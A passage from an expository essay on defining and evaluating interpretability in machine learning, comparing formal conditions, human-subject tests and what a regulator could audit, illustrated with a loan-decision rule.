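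Algorithmic transparency has no direct counterpart among the conditions. The closest is Barbiero and colleagues' distinction between encouraging a condition during training and building it into the model's structure. A condition encouraged during training may hold only approximately and only for data like the training data, while one built into the structure holds whatever weights training finds. Building it in provides the kind of advance guarantee Lipton valued, but doesn't guarantee that training will converge.

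### What the formal conditions leave to people

Researchers can check some of these conditions without a user study. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image of a handwritten digit in deeper and deeper red and asked two vision-language models which of two copies was redder. The models made many mistakes, and their answers could change when the two images swapped places. The researchers had set the amount of red themselves, so they didn't need a human judge. The same check wouldn't work for a concept such as "reliable borrower", where the correct order depends on what people mean by it.

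They argue that once the premises are fixed, a model's degree of interpretability is an objective, formal property that can be determined without a user study. People still have to decide which premises to adopt and how to display and communicate the model's behaviour. A developer has to find out what users mean by each concept and which functions they can reason about before using the formulas to assess interpretability for those users. The earlier paper assumes that the user's class of functions is given.

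This also weakens Barbiero and colleagues' reply to the view that interpretability has no universal mathematical definition because it varies with the user and the task. They say that their conditions are universal and include the user as a variable. This is correct, but most of the disagreement about interpretability is over what to assume about the user. In Slack's study, about a quarter of the answers about small trees were wrong, so it isn't safe to assume even that everyone can reason with small trees.

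*The Standard Interpretable Model* also includes a table comparing existing methods, in which linear models and decision trees fail all three conditions. This reverses the 2019 survey's table, where both families had an entry at every level. Barbiero and colleagues reason that the inputs of these models are only assumed to mean something to the user, and that without this assumption the other two conditions guarantee nothing. That is fair for a tree whose inputs are pixels. But the loan tree meets all three conditions if its two columns are accurate, so the table again rates whole families, when Lipton wanted us to judge particular models.

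The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of how people design models. It tests this on small language models trained on simple stories. A model restricted to 623 concepts had more than ten times the perplexity (a standard measure of error in predicting the next word) of an ordinary model. Adding an unrestricted component closed most of the gap. In the best version, switching this component off recovers the concept-based model intact, but its predictions are then about as poor as before.

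The accuracy therefore comes largely from information that the concepts don't cover. Suppose a lender publishes a readable score but adds a hidden correction based on the applicant's postcode. The published score doesn't explain a refusal that the correction caused. Applying the condition only to the published score is therefore much less useful to the applicant than applying it to the whole decision.

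### Testing what people can do

The behavioural approach starts with people instead of working towards them. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim ranked tests of interpretability in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* by how closely they resemble actual use:

| Level | Who takes part | Example with the loan rule |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users doing the real task | Loan officers handle applications with the rule, and the lender counts their mistakes |
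| Human-grounded | People doing a simplified task | Volunteers see the printed tree and predict the decision for made-up applicants |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the tree's three leaves |

Tests higher in the table cost more but require fewer assumptions. The field experiment at Tapestry is application-grounded, while most of the experiments with trees and rule sets are human-grounded. The last level, functionally grounded, includes proxies such as the number of non-zero weights, which *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) uses to measure a linear model's complexity. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought functionally grounded tests were most appropriate for kinds of models that experiments with people had already validated. By this standard, a leaf count is a reasonable way to compare trees for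 readers like those in an earlier study, but it can't establish that a new group of readers will understand the trees.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan go further and treat interpretability as a latent property that nobody can manipulate or measure directly. Researchers can change factors that may influence it, such as the number of features, the visibility of the weights or the user interface. They can then measure outcomes it may affect, such as how well people predict the model's output, follow good advice or find faults. On this view, users' behaviour should determine what counts as interpretable, rather than the modeller's intuition.

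The loan rule would suit such an experiment because its forms all give the same decisions. A lender could give some officers the tree, others the score and others only the decisions. The lender could also include a few applications on which a clerk had wrongly ticked "guarantor" and see who noticed. The tree might be best for prediction and the score best for spotting errors.

Psychologists infer a latent property such as numerical ability from several tests because people who do well on one tend to do well on the others. In the apartment experiments, however, the presentation that most helped people simulate the model could also make them worse at correcting its mistakes. When outcomes diverge, it is unclear which version is more interpretable, and "interpretability" may be a name for several abilities that need separate measurements. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and Wortman Vaughan partly allow for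 this, since they expect different factors to influence the outcomes in different ways.

The behavioural view also makes it hard to call a model *intrinsically* interpretable. If the interface and the task affect the result, interpretability is a property of the model, its display and its users together. A structural or formal test can still identify models worth trying, but it can't establish that a model is interpretable to people who haven't used it.

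### What a regulator could audit

The proposals differ in how much one can check before involving users.

| Proposal | Can be checked without users | Depends on the audience | Material for an audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated graph | Whether the claims cover every part and match the model's numbers | Whether the claims are comprehensible and the evidence acceptable | The developer's file of claims and evidence |
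| Symmetry conditions | Whether the output changes when the agreed concepts don't, and whether the function has the agreed form | What the concepts mean and which functions users can handle | Tests on the model itself |
| Tests of behaviour | Only proxies, such as the number of leaves | Nearly everything else, including the display and the task | The design, data and results of the experiments |

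Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's model secretly uses postcodes. With access to the complete system, the regulator can change only the postcode in an application and see whether the decision changes. A single changed decision proves that the output depends on more than the declared concepts, though finding none in a thousand applications wouldn't prove that it depends on those concepts alone. The annotations have to cover every input, so the regulator would also notice if a claim about postcodes were missing. An experiment with loan officers would probably not reveal the problem.

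If the regulator instead wants to know whether refused applicants can recognise a mistake in their own case, it has to test applicants, because neither the formulas nor the annotations measure this. It would give them the explanation that the lender sends out, with deliberate mistakes in some copies, and count how many mistakes they find. The result would apply to that explanation and to people like those tested. A lender that refits its model every night couldn't repeat the experiment each time, but it could automatically check that the new model uses the same inputs and has no more parts than the one used in the experiment.
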